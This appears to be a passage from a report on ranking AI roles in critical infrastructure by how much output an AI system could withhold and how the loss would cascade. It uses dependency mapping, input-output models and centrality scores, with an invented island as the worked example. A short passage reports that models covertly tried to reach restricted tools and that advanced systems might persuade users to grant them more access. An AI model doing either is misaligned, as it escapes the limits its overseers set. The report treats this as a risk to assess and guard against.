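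None of these works counts how many of a sector's AI systems can act without approval. For now, analysts have to collect that figure one operator at a time.

### What inventories leave out

Operators will not know all the answers. Thapa and colleagues use the term shadow AI for AI that staff use without approval or documentation, for instance to troubleshoot equipment, write code or analyse an incident. Their main concern is that confidential information leaks to outside companies. For a ranking, it also matters that staff can act on AI advice without anyone recording it. If an engineer asks a public chatbot for a short program and runs it on the company's network, the program has access to the network even though the chatbot does not. The same chatbot may be advising engineers at dozens of companies that report using no AI.

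AI inside purchased products is also easy to miss. Software companies have begun to draw up bills of materials for AI, which list a product's models, data and other parts, but Thapa and colleagues consider the tools for this immature. Responsibility inside a company may also be unclear. One participant in the CSET workshop called AI risk a "hot potato" that senior executives pass around. It makes sense to ask the technology, purchasing and operations departments the same questions and compare their answers. An anonymous staff survey would probably uncover more unapproved use than a manager could.

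Even a complete inventory goes out of date. A company may add a tool to save time and never revisit the decision. Stix and colleagues expect that more advanced systems could also persuade poorly informed users to grant them further access, and Pistillo and colleagues cite tests in which models covertly tried to reach restricted tools. The analyst should therefore date each entry and, where possible, check it against logs of the system's actions that the system cannot edit.

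### Collecting the dependencies

Analysts can map the links between services by adapting a procedure that the US Department of Homeland Security has used since 2009. *Assessing Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* (Breor, 2018) describes how the department carried out more than 80 regional assessments, which typically take about a year each. Officials first find out which decisions the assessment must inform. They study existing maps and plans, choose the most important facilities with the owners' help, and visit some of them to interview the operators using a standard set of questions.

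Working from the top down, analysts might then take a whole electricity grid and work out which areas would lose power if one or two parts failed. Working from the bottom up, they start with a single user, such as a hospital, and use interviews to find out how long its backup supply would last and how much of its work would stop. *Critical infrastructure interdependencies Assessment*, a World Security Report article by two American infrastructure researchers, recommends mapping all the one-way links before looking for services that need each other.

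Breor calls a dependency first-order if a supplier serves the user directly, and second-order if it serves one of the user's suppliers. A drug factory has a first-order dependency on its power company and a second-order dependency on the power company's suppliers. Operators generally know their direct suppliers much better than their indirect ones, and Stergiopoulos and colleagues point out that operators may have little interest in the indirect ones. So it is best to ask each operator only about direct suppliers and build the longer chains by joining the answers.

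The same two directions work for AI roles. From the top down, an AI developer or cloud company could say which operators use its models. From the bottom up, the interviewer can add a few questions to the standard set:

- Which AI systems can change something before a person approves it?
- If this system stopped now, how much output would you lose in the first hour and in the first day?
- Who would do its work, and when did they last do it without help?
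- Which outside failures would stop the AI system itself?

### Checking the map against past failures

People can be wrong about what they depend on, and they discover some dependencies only during an outage. Records of past failures offer a partial check. In *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) looked for patterns in a database of serious disruptions, updated daily from news reports. By June 2009 it held more than 4,500 events from around the world.

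Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011), in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, found in news reports that cascading failures followed a small number of one-way paths around energy and telecommunications, and that most stopped quickly. Experts at the time had feared that infrastructures had many hidden links through which a failure might spread. Setola and Theocharidou (2016), in *Modelling Dependencies Between Critical Infrastructures*, add from the same line of research that failures caused by another infrastructure were about twice as frequent as the failures that set them off. The researchers had not observed any case in which one infrastructure brought down a second and then could not recover because it needed the second.

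Van Eeten and colleagues thought their findings weakened the case for more intrusive government oversight. Whether or not they were right, the findings are useful for mapping dependencies. If operators say in interviews that everything strongly depends on everything else, they are probably exaggerating. Electricity and telecommunications are the right places to look first.

The records have limits, though. Journalists report failures the public notices, and they may lose interest before the last effects appear, which would make cascades look shorter than they are. The data also end in 2009, well before operators had anything like today's AI systems. If the records show no link between two power companies and a water company, that is some evidence against a link, but not against one that runs through an AI system nobody had installed by then.

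### Putting numbers on the links

The strength of a link is the fraction of a supplier's loss that passes directly to the user:

user's direct loss = link strength × supplier's loss

If payments need communications with a strength of 0.6, and communications lose half their output, payments lose 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%.

Analysts often take these numbers from financial accounts, assuming that an industry depends most on the suppliers it pays most. The data are easy to get, but *Critical infrastructure dependency assessment using input-output inoperability model* (Setola, 2009) argues that money is only one of many dimensions of dependency. A payments company may spend a tiny part of its budget on electricity but be unable to work without it. The error could be very large for AI roles, because a haulage company might pay only a few thousand pounds a year for the system that plans all its journeys.

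The alternative is to interview people who know how the services behave in a crisis. Setola (2008), in *A Methodology to Estimate Input-output Inoperability Model Parameters*, applied this approach to Italian infrastructure. He recorded the length of the outage each expert had in mind, how confident the expert was and how reliable the expert seemed. His 2009 work uses fuzzy sets, a mathematical way of handling words such as "serious" that have no sharp boundary. A weighted average gives the general idea. Suppose one expert puts a link at 0.7 and has a weight of 0.9, while a less reliable one puts it at 0.3 and has a weight of 0.3. The estimate is

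(0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6

The analyst should also keep the original range of 0.3 to 0.7, because two experts who disagree that much haven't established a figure of 0.6.

Stergiopoulos and colleagues start from the risk assessments that operators already carry out. Each link gets a likelihood that the failure will spread, an impact from 1 to 9, a time until the full impact arrives, and a label for slow, linear or rapid growth. Times are steps on a scale from 1 to 10, on which 4 means 12 hours and 7 means a week. With a full impact *I* at step *T*, the impact at an earlier step *t* is

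- slow: *I* to the power *t*/*T*
- linear: *I* × *t*/*T*
- rapid: *I* × log *t* ÷ log *T*

For a link whose full impact of 8 takes a week to arrive, the impact after 12 hours is about 3.3 with slow growth, 4.6 with linear growth and 5.7 with rapid growth. Because the steps on the scale are very uneven, even the "slow" link reaches about two fifths of its full impact in 12 hours, which is only 7% of a week. Anyone who borrows these formulas should check the results against what operators say would happen in hours and days.

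Any fixed number also leaves out the effect of backups. A telephone exchange with eight hours of battery power is barely affected by a one-hour blackout but stops working if a longer one drains the batteries. *Time-varying input-output inoperability model* (Conte, Oliva and Setola, 2013) accounts for this by letting link strengths change with the severity and length of the disruption, using the experience of Italian operators. Links may also have thresholds. Setola and Theocharidou describe research in which a user is affected only once the supply falls below the level it needs, so a slight drop in water pressure may have no effect.

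Dependencies also change with circumstances. A hospital doesn't need diesel on a normal day, but if a storm cuts the power and it has to run on a generator, it soon needs a fuel delivery, which requires a driver and a clear road. Setola and Theocharidou recommend considering four states (normal, stressed, crisis and recovery) because operators may not realise that each has its own dependencies. This is probably true of AI roles too. Staff at a water company who could manage without their planning system in an ordinary week might not be able to in a flood, so the interviewer should ask about emergencies as well as normal operation.

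### The links AI adds

Pendleton and colleagues emphasise that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps to run services that it also needs, including electricity and water for its data centres and telecommunications to carry its output. A map should therefore include AI services as a separate node, with links going in and out.

This creates loops that rarely appear in the news records. A power company uses AI to manage the grid, the AI runs in a data centre, and the data centre buys power from the grid. The loop isn't necessarily dangerous. If the data centre has generators and three days of fuel, the AI can keep running through a shorter blackout and help restore power. To tell whether a loop is dangerous, an analyst has to ask where each model runs and how long that site could operate on its own.

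Other new links exist only in software, as when one company's AI system takes another's forecast as its input. Thapa and colleagues write that physical failures can take hours to spread, which leaves operators time to respond, while failures between automated systems spread at machine speed. They also warn that protective AI systems could make a disturbance worse if each keeps reacting to what the others do. This is all plausible, but they acknowledge that there is still little evidence of AI-driven cascades between sectors. It would be sensible to mark such links on a map as suspected until an operator or an incident confirms them.

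### The island's roles and links

In the invented island country, the analysts revise their list of services after the interviews. They had dropped road freight because people still planned the routes, but they restore it on learning that the haulage companies have handed dispatch to an AI system. They remove AI services as a separate entry because the island's operators use models that run in data centres abroad, which a power cut on the island wouldn't stop. Instead, they record which model runs each role and count a lost connection to those data centres as a communications failure.

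That leaves five services. To keep the arithmetic short, each has one AI role. All the figures are invented.

| Service | AI role | What it may do without approval | Share of output it can withhold | How people undo its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balancing supply and demand | Make small adjustments to supply | 5% | Control-room staff return to standard settings |
| Communications | Managing network traffic | Reroute or limit traffic | 20% | Engineers restore saved settings |
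| Payments | Checking for fraud | Refuse payments | 50% | Bank staff release payments by hand |
| Freight | Dispatching lorries | Assign loads and routes | 60% | Planners draw up new routes, but late goods stay late |
| Water | Monitoring and planning | Change pumping schedules | 10% | Operators run the pumps by hand |

The shares are smaller than the systems' workload would suggest. AI handles most of the balancing on the island's grid, for example, but older automatic controls would keep nearly all the power flowing without it. The fraud checker screens almost every payment, but the banks have agreed to let smaller payments through if it stops.

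The next table shows how the services depend on one another. Each row is a dependent service, and each column is a supplier. The numbers are link strengths, so the 0.5 in the communications row means that if electricity lost some fraction of its output, communications would directly lose half that fraction.

| Service | Needs electricity | Needs communications | Needs payments |
|---|---|---|---|
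| Electricity | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| Communications | 0.5 | – | 0 |
| Payments | 0.2 | 0.6 | – |
| Freight | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Water | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

Freight and water have no columns because none of the other services needs them. Electricity can do without the waterworks because the power stations use seawater for cooling. Leaving out the links to freight is reasonable only for a short disruption, since the power company would eventually run out of spare parts that arrive by lorry. Electricity and communications are the only two services that need each other, so the island has a single loop.

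Electricity and communications each support all four of the other services, while a loss in freight does not affect the others. An analyst who looked only at the first table would still rank the freight role highest, followed by payments, communications, water and electricity.

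## Estimating knock-on losses with input-output models

The island's two tables show how much of each service an AI role could withhold and which services would suffer next. An input-output model combines them into one figure for the total loss. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these models to calculate how much each industry has to produce to meet a given demand. Making a car requires steel, making steel requires electricity, and power stations need some steel themselves. An order for one more car therefore raises output in all three industries, followed by smaller increases in steel and electricity as those two industries supply each other.

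*Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (Haimes and Jiang, 2001) applied the same reasoning to failures. It tracked inoperability, the fraction of a service's normal output that is not delivered. *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures* (Haimes, Santos and colleagues, 2008) recommends the resulting inoperability input-output model partly because it is cheap, since US government statistics already record what industries buy from one another.

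### The equation and its inverse

In Leontief's accounts, an industry's output equals what other industries buy from it plus what final customers buy. If final customers buy less, output falls by

Δx = A\*Δx + Δf

Here Δx lists each industry's lost output, Δf lists the drop in final purchases, and A\* shows how much each industry needs from every other per unit of its own output. Dividing each industry's loss by its normal output turns sums of money into fractions, and the equation becomes

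q = Aq + c

- q lists the total loss in each service.
- c lists the direct losses, meaning those that come straight from the original event.
- A is the table of link strengths, with a row for each dependent service and a column for each service it depends on.

Suppose the steel industry normally produces 100 units and sells 30 of them to carmakers. If the carmakers close, steel loses 30% of its output, so the number in the steel row and car column is 0.3.

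In that example the harm travels from the customer back to the supplier. Analysts usually apply the model to national accounts this way, with c standing for a fall in demand. The island's table instead traces harm from a failed supplier to the services that need it, because its analysts asked operators what they would lose in an outage. Both directions use the same algebra but need different numbers in A, so a table built for one gives wrong answers for the other.

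Solving the equation takes two steps. Moving Aq to the left gives (I − A)q = c, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Then

q = (I − A)⁻¹c

The inverse looks mysterious, but it is shorthand for an endless sum:

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

The I term gives the direct loss. The A term adds what the failed service's customers lose, the A² term adds what their customers lose, and so on.

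On the island, a direct 10% loss of electricity reduces communications by 5%, water by 6%, payments by 2% and freight by 1% in the first round. In the second round, the loss of communications reduces payments by another 3% and electricity by another 1%. That 1% loss starts the same process again at a tenth of the size, so electricity's total loss is 10% + 1% + 0.1% + …, or about 11.1%.

The total loss stays finite because each trip round the loop between electricity and communications multiplies the loss by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If that product were 1 or more, the added losses would not shrink with each trip, and the formula could not give the total loss.

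Even a table that passes this test can produce impossible results, because the equation doesn't limit losses to 100%. *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, 2025) gives an example with two services. The first loses 60% of its output if the second stops, and the second loses 30% if the first stops. A direct loss of 80% in the second service leaves it 98% inoperable and the first 59% inoperable. By the same arithmetic, a direct loss of 100% would make the second service 122% inoperable. Analysts should treat the model as a guide to moderate disruptions and cap its results at 100% for severe ones.

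### Losses on the island

The analysts now give each of the five services in turn a direct loss of 10% and solve for q. Each row of the table shows the result of one such failure.

| Direct loss of 10% in | Electricity | Communications | Payments | Freight | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Communications | 2.2% | 11.1% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
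| Payments | 0 | 0 | 10% | 4% | 0 |
| Freight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

To rank the failures, the analysts need to decide how much a lost percentage point matters in each service. They first use the value of each service's normal daily output, in millions of the local currency: 2 for electricity, 3 for communications, 8 for payments, 6 for freight and 1 for water. They multiply each service's fractional loss by its value and add up the results.

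A communications failure causes the largest loss, at 1.36 million a day, followed by failures of electricity (1.21 million), payments (1.04 million), freight (0.60 million) and water (0.10 million). About 70% of the loss from a communications failure falls on payments and freight, the two most valuable services.

But a day without water endangers people far more than the price of water suggests. So the analysts repeat the sum with safety weights, rough scores for the danger to life: 3 for electricity, 2 for communications, 1 for payments, 3 for freight and 6 for water. Electricity now ranks first with 1.08, followed by communications with 0.70, water with 0.60, freight with 0.30 and payments with 0.22. Much of electricity's score comes from the pumps that stop during a power cut.

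Neither set of weights is more correct. A finance ministry and a health ministry could agree on every link in the table and still disagree about which service to protect first. Publishing both rankings seems better than blending them into one score, which would hide that disagreement.

### From services to roles

The calculations so far assume the same 10% loss for each service, but the share that an AI role can withhold ranges from 5% of electricity to 60% of freight. Because the equation is linear, withholding 50% of a service does five times the damage of withholding 10%, so the analysts only have to scale the earlier results.

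| Service | 10% loss, output values | 10% loss, safety weights | AI role, output values | AI role, safety weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.21 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Communications | 1.36 | 0.70 | 2.71 | 1.40 |
| Payments | 1.04 | 0.22 | 5.20 | 1.10 |
| Freight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| Water | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

By output value, the fraud checker in the payments system is now the most damaging role, followed by the lorry dispatcher and the system that manages network traffic. The role in electricity comes a distant fourth. With safety weights, electricity ranks first among the services, but its AI role ranks last among the roles because the AI system on this island can cause only a limited blackout.

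So a ranking of services can't substitute for a ranking of roles. A government that used it that way would put its safeguards in the power company's control room and leave the fraud checker without any.

Multiplying each role's share by the value of its service, without knock-on effects, gives payments 4.0, freight 3.6, communications 0.6, and electricity and water 0.1 each. This is the same order as with the dependency table, except that electricity and water tie. The table matters more with safety weights, where it moves communications from fourth place to second. An analyst short of time could start with the simple multiplication and interview people about dependencies only for roles in services that many other services use.

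The ranking also shows how an operator could make a role less dangerous. If the banks agreed to let more payments through whenever the fraud checker was down, so that an outage could block only 25% of them, the fraud checker's score would fall from 5.20 to 2.60, just below that of the role in communications.

All these scores cover a single system that stops, not one that corrupts or steers its service.

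### RAND's ranking of national functions

Prier, Strong and Welburn (2023) ranked CISA's 55 National Critical Functions in *Interdependence Across the National Critical Functions*, a RAND working paper that is the closest thing to an official-scale version of this exercise. They matched the functions to industries in IMPLAN, a database of American economic accounts. Air transport corresponds to one industry. Other functions needed several industries, and some had to share one, so transmitting and distributing electricity get the same score.

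For each function, they then calculated a multiplier, the total value linked to one dollar of its output. They chose a method named after the economist Ambica Ghosh, which follows products forward to the industries that buy them, because they expected much larger effects on customers than on suppliers.

Moving materials by pipeline has the highest multiplier in the paper's table, at 1.81, so each dollar of pipeline services corresponds to $1.81 across all the functions. The multiplier is 1.80 for capital markets, 1.70 for radio and television broadcasting, 1.64 for "Educate and Train", 1.63 for payments, 1.43 for water and only 1.18 for electricity distribution. The abstract lists the core communications network among the top functions, but the table gives it 1.51, behind 13 others.

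Nine functions, including producing food, providing housing and operating government, have no score, mostly because they were too broad to match to an industry. Six more, including law enforcement, elections and emergency management, score exactly 1.00 because the researchers treated them as government activity. The other 40 functions have a measured multiplier. The 15 without one include law enforcement and operating government, which matter a good deal in a ranking of AI roles.

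Schools surprisingly outrank the electricity grid. Prier and colleagues don't give a specific reason, though they suggest that disruption to education during the COVID-19 pandemic might have been a particular concern. The most likely explanation is the measure itself. A multiplier is a ratio per dollar, so it doesn't reflect a function's size, and Prier and colleagues warn that a large function with a low multiplier may matter more than a small one with a high multiplier. It also doesn't reflect urgency, though pupils can make up a lost week of school more easily than a hospital can go a week without power.

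Another table in the same paper supports this reading. It shows how much each function contributes to every other, after combining some of them into 33 groups. Fuel extraction has the largest total contribution, consumer banking ranks second, and education ranks 28th. Nearly all of education's total is its own output, and very little goes to the other functions.

Oosterhaven and Többen (2017), in *On the sensitivity of impact estimates for fixed ratios assumptions*, write that economists generally consider the Ghosh method extremely implausible as a description of physical output, because it treats all inputs as interchangeable. In such a model, "cars may drive without gasoline and factories may work without labour". If so, the method is poorly suited to identifying which services would stop when another failed.

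Prier and colleagues say that the multipliers show the strength of economic ties and do not rank the functions by importance to society. They recommend using the multipliers alongside a qualitative account of how functions depend on each other. If the list were used alone to rank AI roles, it would place an AI tutor above a system that balances the grid.

### A few crucial firms in Hungary

RAND's figures describe whole industries, but an AI role sits inside a particular organisation. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, show how much firms can differ from their industry's average. They used anonymised value added tax records to reconstruct the supply network between 91,595 companies in Hungary in 2017, keeping every link with at least two recurring transactions.

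They then simulated the failure of each company in turn. The failed company's customers ran short of supplies, its suppliers lost a buyer, and both effects spread through the network until nothing more changed. For each company affected, the researchers counted only the worse of the two effects. The failed company's score is the fraction of the network's output that is lost if no other company takes its place.

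The most important assumption is about what a company does when an input runs out. In the researchers' main scenario, a manufacturer needs all its physical inputs in fixed proportions, so a tyre factory stops without rubber, though it only slows down without consultants. Shops and service companies can carry on with less of any input. The researchers also assumed that a supplier with a small market share is easier to replace than one with a large share.

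Thirty-two companies, or 0.035% of the total, each put about 23% of national output at risk. That share fell steeply for the companies ranked below them, and it exceeded 1% for only 165 companies in all, or 0.2% of the total.

The 32 companies in the top group have almost the same score because about two thirds of them form a tight core in which each company needs the others, so if any one fails they all do. The remaining third supply the core. Many of these suppliers are small and would hardly matter if they sold to other companies instead. Larger companies tended to score higher across the whole economy, but sizes within the top group varied by a factor of around 10,000. *Identifying Critical IT Products and Services* (Romanosky, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that smaller but better-connected American technology suppliers can create disproportionate risk.

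Industry averages hid nearly all of this. Diem and colleagues compared three shocks to the makers of electronic components: an 18% loss spread over all 69 firms, the complete failure of one firm, and a 59% loss at another. All three are the same size in the industry's accounts, but they affected very different parts of the economy. Two firms picked at random from that industry had a 56% chance of sharing no supplier industries.

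This suggests looking beyond the big operators when ranking AI roles. Companies that repair machinery were among the 32. If one small repair company looked after most of a country's power stations and an AI system planned its visits, that role would have much of the stations' importance. A list of the largest employers or the heaviest users of AI would probably leave the company out.

The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. When the researchers let every company cope with shortages gradually, the top group disappeared. When they made every input essential, it grew to 66 companies, each threatening about 42% of output. Only 20 of the 32 companies in the top group in 2016 were still there a year later. The study also leaves out imports and exports, which is a serious gap for a small trading country. The concentration of risk in a few well-connected companies is believable, but a regulator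 should check any company on such a list by asking it which inputs it could do without.

### Substitutes and the problem with fixed proportions

Economists have criticised the inoperability model on several grounds. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, argue that it is a straightforward, though potentially very relevant, application of standard input-output analysis. If they are right, it shares that method's weaknesses, chiefly the assumption that each industry keeps buying inputs in the same proportions from the same suppliers.

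In reality, a company that can't get a part from its usual supplier looks for another supplier. Oosterhaven and Többen tested how much this matters using the 2013 German floods. They began with a model in which firms, households and governments could adapt almost freely, then added restrictions one at a time.

For the Danube flood in Bavaria, indirect losses across Germany were about 5% of the direct loss when everybody could adapt, 13% under the assumptions of an ordinary input-output model, and 64% when the researchers also fixed what households, governments and investors bought and where they bought it. For the Elbe flood in Saxony, the corresponding figures were 5%, 10% and 125%. The researchers also cite a comparison of flood models for the Po delta in Italy, in which the model with fixed proportions predicted national losses 1.5 to 7 times those of more flexible models.

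The detailed results of the German test count less against the inoperability model than the headline result does. The researchers consider it reasonable to assume that a factory can't change its mix of inputs in the short run, and adding that assumption alone didn't change the losses in Bavaria. The losses grew once firms also had to keep the same suppliers. The most extreme figures come from restrictions that the basic inoperability model doesn't include.

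For AI roles, a lot depends on whether another supplier is available. If one haulage company's dispatch system stopped, its rivals could take the loads, unless the same AI model ran dispatch for all of them and failed everywhere at once. The assumption of fixed proportions is therefore probably less misleading for a correlated defection than for a flood, at least over the first few days.

Oosterhaven (2017) argues in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model* that the model leaves out most of a disaster's positive effects, such as extra business for undamaged competitors, and tends to overestimate the negative effects it includes. He concludes that the model is "not suited to prioritize industries for policy interventions".

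Some services are much easier to replace than others, so an overestimate can inflate scores unequally and change the ranking. Suppose the island's shops could take cash for half the payments that a communications failure now blocks. The link from communications to payments would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Communications would then drop from first place to third by output value, with a score of 1.01, behind payments at 1.04 and electricity at 1.03. An analyst should therefore ask about substitutes for each important link before trusting a close result.

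Another objection, from Oosterhaven and Többen, is that analysts count part of the damage twice when they convert a loss of supply into a loss of demand, as the standard version requires. Something similar could happen on the island if the power company reported a 10% loss that already included the effects of failing communications, and the analysts entered the full 10% as a direct loss. The model would then add those effects again. To avoid this, the interviewer needs to ask for the loss excluding any knock-on effects.

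Measuring in money causes two problems. In the link table, spending on an input is a poor guide to how badly a company needs it. Setola and colleagues use technical and operational data instead. Money can also mislead as a measure of the final harm, and better data on the links won't fix that. Ranking by monetary loss put water last on the island, even though water had the highest safety weight.

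### Dynamic versions

Haimes and his colleagues accept some of the criticism. They acknowledge that the basic model gives no detail about recovery and averages over a whole region, so it may overlook damage concentrated in one place. They also describe how competition, spare capacity and changes in what people buy can dampen a disruption. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, for instance, refineries that relied less on oil from the Gulf of Mexico found crude easier to get. The group has built one version of the model that links several regions and another that follows losses over time.

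The version that follows losses over time uses the equation

q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[Aq(t) + c(t) − q(t)]

Here t is the day and K contains a recovery speed for each service. The term in brackets is the gap between a service's present loss and the loss it would settle at if its suppliers stayed in their present state. Each day the service closes a fraction of that gap. With a speed of 0.33, a service that starts 60% inoperable but has healthy suppliers and no continuing damage will be about 40% inoperable the next day and 27% the day after. If the direct damage stays constant, the losses settle at the original equation's solution.

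Following losses over time lets analysts add up the cost of a whole disruption, including a small but long one, and take stocks into account. *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model* (Barker and Santos, 2009) extends the equation so that a company can supply customers from its warehouse while production is down. For services that can't be stored, Barker and Santos suggest counting backup capacity, such as spare generators, as the stock. Employees who could dispatch lorries by hand for two days would count in much the same way.

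FFI, Norway's defence research institute, found that the dynamic model gives insights into resilience that are hard to get otherwise. The institute recommended building a database of dependency tables to cover a wide range of scenarios.

But a model that tracks time still doesn't account for substitution if its link table stays fixed. Conte and colleagues let the links change with the length and severity of an outage, as described earlier. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues do something similar for a simulated power grid and water network. They ran 1,000 random failures in each direction and estimated a separate link strength for each level of disruption.

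With the power grid 80% inoperable, the fixed and variable links both predicted that the water network would lose 74% of its output. With the grid 50% inoperable, the fixed link predicted a 47% loss and the variable link 19%. The researchers had set the fixed link to match severe failures, so the size of the gap partly reflects that choice. The gap still shows that a number taken from an interview about the worst case can greatly overstate the losses from a moderate failure.

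They also used the model to test a remedy. The water network had a single treatment plant whose failure could shut down the whole system. Giving that plant its own emergency generator cut the initial loss of water after an 80% power failure from about 75% to 45%. Analysts could test fallbacks for AI roles the same way, by reducing the share a role can withhold, or weakening a link, and solving the equation again. This only requires the model to show which change helps most, which is easier than predicting the loss itself.

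## Ranking by position in the network

The input-output model needs a strength for every link, which is impractical to collect for a country with thousands of organisations. Analysts can instead rank services by their position on the map of dependencies, where each service is a node and each dependency is a link. They assume that a service matters more if many others need it, or if it stands between others that deal with each other. A centrality is a number that scores a node's importance from its position.

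### Five measures

The simplest measure is degree, the number of links a node has. To rank nodes by the harm their failure would cause, analysts count only the links to services that depend on the node. Its suppliers affect how likely it is to fail, but not what happens when it does. This count leaves out failures that spread beyond direct dependents, and it treats all links as equally important.

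Strength adds up the strengths of the links instead of counting them. If aᵢⱼ is the strength with which service i needs service j, the strength of j is

sⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

This also covers only one step, but a strong link counts for more than a weak one.

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

b(v) = Σ σ(s,t,v) ÷ σ(s,t)

Here σ(s,t) is the number of shortest routes from node s to node t, σ(s,t,v) is the number of those routes that pass through v, and the sum covers every pair of other nodes. Mark Newman explains in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* that the score measures how much of a flow will pass through a node if the flow mostly follows the shortest routes.

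Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if the services that need it have high scores themselves:

eⱼ = (1/r) Σᵢ aᵢⱼeᵢ

The number r is the largest eigenvalue of the link table. After losses have been spreading for a long time, each round shrinks them to roughly r times their previous size. In their textbook *Economic Networks* (2022), Sargent and Stachurski simulate a random burst of demand across 15 American industries. By the fourth round of orders, activity had settled into a fixed pattern with manufacturing busiest, and a different burst soon led to the same pattern. Eigenvector scores describe that pattern, so they apply to the late rounds of a disturbance.

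Katz centrality starts every node with a score of 1 and adds a share of the scores of the services that need it:

kⱼ = 1 + β Σᵢ aᵢⱼkᵢ

This score assumes that a failure can take any route, including loops, and β sets how quickly the effect fades with each step. Lawyer (2014), in *Understanding the spreading power of all nodes in a network*, notes that this kind of score becomes degree as β approaches zero, and eigenvector centrality as β approaches its upper limit of 1/r. When losses die out by themselves, as they do on the island, analysts can leave β at 1.

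### Matching the measure to the flow

Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, sorted flows by the routes they take and the way they spread. A parcel is in only one place at a time, gossip is copied from one person to the next, and a broadcast reaches everyone in range at once. He showed with simulations that the standard centrality formulas give the "wrong" answer for flows they were not designed for. He added that the most common measures do not suit most of the flows researchers usually study.

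A service failure spreads most like a broadcast. A power cut affects all the power company's customers at once, then those customers' own customers, by every available route. Strength and Katz scores suit this kind of spread quite well, but betweenness doesn't.

Betweenness is better suited to information that passes through an intermediary. *Network Centrality Metrics Based on Unrestricted Paths, Walks and Cycles* (2025) cites an older argument that links betweenness to social power, because a person who stands between others can control what they learn. Suppose six departments of a firm send each other all their messages through an AI assistant. If the assistant stopped, they could telephone instead, so the firm would lose little output. But the assistant lies between all 15 pairs of departments, which gives it the highest possible betweenness score. Betweenness may therefore identify roles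 that could steer an organisation but would rank near the bottom by lost output. Control theory has further measures for this.

*Zoo of Centralities* (2025), a catalogue of centrality measures, lists 19 in the betweenness family alone. With so many available, analysts should pick a measure before they see which ranking it produces.

### The island's scores

The five measures give these scores for the invented island, using the same link strengths as before. The eigenvector scores add up to 1.

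| Service | Degree | Strength | Betweenness | Eigenvector | Katz (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.61 | 3.44 |
| Communications | 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.39 | 2.93 |
| Payments | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Freight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Degree does not rank electricity above or below communications. It is even less useful for dense networks, such as the network of international bank lending in *Economic Networks*, where almost every country is linked to every other.

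Betweenness is zero for all five services because any service that can affect another has a direct link to it, so no shortest route needs an intermediary. This calculation treats every link as equally long. Analysts could instead compare routes by multiplying the link strengths along each one and choose the strongest. Electricity then affects payments more through communications (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3) than directly (0.2). By this measure, communications is an intermediary on two routes and electricity on one.

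Payments gets an eigenvector score of zero even though freight needs it, because the score reflects losses in the late rounds, and only services that belong to a loop or supply one keep losses going that long. The zero is misleading because most of the damage happens early. Katz scores avoid this problem by counting the early rounds too. When electricity directly loses 10% of its output, losses across all five services total 34.4 percentage points. Of these, 10 are the direct loss, 14 come in the first round, 6.8 in the second and 3.6 in all later rounds.

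### Why Katz scores match the input-output model

Solving the Katz equation for all five services at once, with β at 1, gives

kᵀ = 1ᵀ(I − A)⁻¹

where 1ᵀ is a row of ones. The other term is the inverse from the input-output model, and multiplying it by a row of ones adds up each of its columns. The electricity column holds the losses in all five services for each unit of electricity directly lost. Its sum is 3.44, which is the 34.4 points divided by the original 10.

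So the two methods agree by construction, and a Katz ranking is not an independent check on an input-output ranking. If an operator overstated the strength of a link, both rankings would contain the same mistake.

Economists use the same calculations under other names. *Economic Networks* shows that the standard output multiplier, the total effect of an extra dollar of demand, is a Katz score. A common measure of how far upstream an industry lies, which uses the Ghosh method, is also a Katz score. RAND's multipliers for the National Critical Functions come from the Ghosh method too, so they are presumably Katz scores.

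The Katz scores differ from the earlier rankings only in the row of ones, which makes 1% of the water supply count as much as 1% of payments. If analysts replace the ones with the value of each service's output, communications moves ahead of electricity, as it did before. *The Network Adaptive Market Hypothesis* (2026) similarly gives each node its own starting value in a model of financial markets.

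None of the five measures accounts for what AI systems do. Multiplying each Katz score by the share of output the AI role can withhold gives 0.70 for payments, 0.60 for freight, 0.59 for communications, 0.17 for electricity and 0.10 for water. So electricity again ranks much lower by role than by service. Freight and communications are close enough to treat as tied.

### Losing hubs and losing nodes at random

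In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási gave the best-known evidence that position matters. They compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links joined random pairs of nodes, so most nodes had about four links. In the other, new nodes tended to attach to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few highly connected hubs. They removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average length of the shortest route between pairs of remaining nodes.

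In the network with hubs, losing a random 5% of the nodes left the average route length unchanged, but losing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the network without hubs, it made little difference which nodes were lost. When the best-connected nodes were removed first, the network with hubs broke into fragments after losing about 18% of its nodes, and the one without hubs after losing about 28%.

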